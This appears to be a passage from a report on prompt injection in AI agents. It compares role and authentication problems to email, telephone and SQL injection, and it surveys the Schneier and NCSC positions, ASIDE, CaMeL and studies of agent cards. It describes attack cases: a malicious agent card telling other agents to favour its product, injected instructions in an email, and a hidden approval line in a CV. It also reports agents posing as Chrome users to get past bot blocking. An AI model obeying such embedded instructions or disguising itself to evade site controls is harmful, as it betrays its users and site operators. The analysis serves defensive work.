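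Few cards are public so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. They don't report how many were signed. Two reviewers judged 27 of the cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for other agents to recommend its own product first when asked about cryptocurrency tools. A signature would have confirmed who published that instruction, but the instruction would have been just as manipulative.

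Web Bot Auth is a similar idea for bots that visit websites. The bot signs part of each request, and the website verifies the signature with the bot's published key. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes using it to recognise agents that act for individual users, as well as bots that work for one company. The standards are unfinished. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft that defines how a bot should describe itself and its keys, was in its fifth version on 27 October 2026.

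The Index found that only one of its 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests. Six others used browser identifiers and network addresses that made them look like people using Chrome. These figures count products, so they don't show what share of agent traffic is signed.

Bulk email senders authenticate because it helps their mail arrive, but a web agent that identifies itself may lose access it would have had anonymously. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria set up a website with Cloudflare's free AI-blocking controls switched on and sent seven browsing agents to it. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only the seventh, Manus, probably because Manus had identified itself.

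These mechanisms authenticate endpoints, not the text that the endpoints return. OAuth and Web Bot Auth protect the party that the agent contacts. OAuth lets a tool server decide which agents may use an account, and Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise a bot. A signed A2A card helps the agent by showing who wrote the other agent's description, but it doesn't cover the results that the other agent later sends.

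Suppose an assistant logs in to its user's email account through a well-run MCP server. The server has checked the assistant's credentials, and an encrypted connection has confirmed the server's identity. The server then returns a stranger's message that contains instructions for the assistant. Although every check has passed, the model still has to recognise that the instructions didn't come from its user.

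### Telephone tones and database commands

Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection to telephone fraud in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) because both exploit a channel that carries both commands and data. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency response team, uses the same example to introduce the problem in language models.

Schneier also said where his comparison fails. Telephone engineers could move commands to another channel because a phone conversation doesn't need to control the switch. In a language model, the data is supposed to affect what the program does, so he concluded that "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands". But a few paragraphs later, he predicted that a researcher would eventually find a way to do it.

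He was still undecided in January 2026. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, he and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable at one point, but later say, more carefully, that they don't know whether a model that processes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel could ever be immune.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, addresses a different comparison and warns that developers who know SQL injection may expect too much of a fix for prompt injection. SQL injection has an exact remedy, the parameterised query. The application sends the command with blanks and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore argues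 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

David C suggests thinking of a "confused deputy" rather than code injection. A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Developers can repair an ordinary one, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and so advises assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and using ordinary code to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the organisation may need to do the job without a language model.

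OpenAI compared forged chat markers to SQL injection in 2023, and this doesn't really conflict with the NCSC's position. The tokenizer is an exact program, so encoding untrusted text separately does much the same job as a parameterised query. The NCSC's objection applies to the next step, when the model processes the text and determines how much it affects the output.

David C's argument is less convincing as a claim about every possible model. Edelman and colleagues proved that a small transformer can identify the speaker exactly from reserved tokens, so next-token prediction doesn't rule this out. Labeling every token, as ASIDE does, also gives the model a distinction that ordinary prompts lack. But the proof doesn't show that training will produce such a model, and a model that identifies the speaker correctly may still follow the wrong instruction.

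Readers of Schneier's blog took both sides of this argument in June and July 2026, in the comments on *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, his post about the role-confusion study by Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues had written that defence would remain whack-a-mole until models achieved "genuine role perception". One reader, Chris, proposed adding a special prefix to every internal token, stripping it from all input and retraining the model, and thought this would fix the problem. The ASIDE experiments suggest it would only partly work, because those models still obeyed some text that carried an unforgeable data label. Another reader, Clive Robinson, doubted that role perception could ever be infallible, since people have never managed it either. He would treat prompt injection like social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules.

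An earlier reader asked why anyone should hold an AI assistant to a higher standard than a human one, who can also be tricked. Schneier replied that it matters whether the two make the same kinds of mistakes. People have much more experience with how human assistants fail than with how AI assistants do.

Some researchers expect architectural changes to succeed where training hasn't, either inside the model (ASIDE) or in the software around it (CaMeL). David C of the NCSC recommends the software approach and cites the CaMeL paper, so the NCSC's pessimism about models doesn't extend to the systems built around them.

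### Likenesses and differences

| | Email, routing and telephone calls | Roles in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the sender | Originally unchecked | Markers in the same sequence as the content |
| Older users | Must keep working | Must keep working |
| Who has to upgrade | Many independent organisations | One company for most of a hosted service, several for an open model |
| Speed of replacement | Often decades | Quick for hosted models, slow for downloaded copies |
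| Method of checking | Exact comparison or signature | Exact in the tokenizer, learned in the model |
| Unauthenticated content | The receiver can often refuse it | The agent often has to read it |

Upgrading is easier for hosted models than for email because fewer parties have to act. DMARC depends on every domain owner and receiving provider, while a hosted model provider can protect the role markers of all its customers with one decision. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few companies could cover most of them. However, a mistake by one of these companies would also affect many products at once.

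AI standards also change faster. DMARC took eleven years to go from an informational document to the standards track, while MCP, which began with no required authentication, reached its fourth version in about a year. Deployed servers lagged behind the specification, but many don't last long. Padilla found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared after three days. If developers rebuild such servers often, a safer default could reach many of them quickly. It would reach the servers that Padilla rated critical more slowly, because only nine of those 41 had disappeared.

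The comparison breaks most clearly over exact checking. Given the same message and records, a DMARC check returns the same result whichever company runs it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave nine language models the same instructions and asked them to judge the same 260 deliberately manipulative agent cards. The best model caught 92.3% and the worst 25.8%. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine, also judged the 310 real cards, flagging 25 of the 28 that the human reviewers distrusted and 14 of the 282 they considered harmless. Judging whether a card is manipulative is harder than judging who wrote it, so these figures don't measure how often models mistake roles. But models also learn to recognize roles, and a provider has to test that ability again with every new model, whereas a mail server's DMARC check doesn't change when the company buys a new spam filter.

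Finally, a mail server can reject a message that fails authentication, and a router can discard an invalid route, but an agent often can't refuse a stranger's text because its task is to read it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores job applicants' CVs. An applicant might hide a sentence in the CV that tells the system to approve it. The CV is authentic, the applicant is entitled to send it, and the system has to let its contents influence the score. Authentication can establish who wrote the hidden sentence, but not which sentences in the CV should count as evidence and which as attempts to give orders.

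David C repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The CV system could then produce a score but not book an interview. The rule is more limiting when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, such as by paying an emailed invoice. Schneier and Raghavan think an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of the three at once. For a drive-through restaurant they would choose fast and secure, with an agent that understands food orders and passes everything else to a manager.
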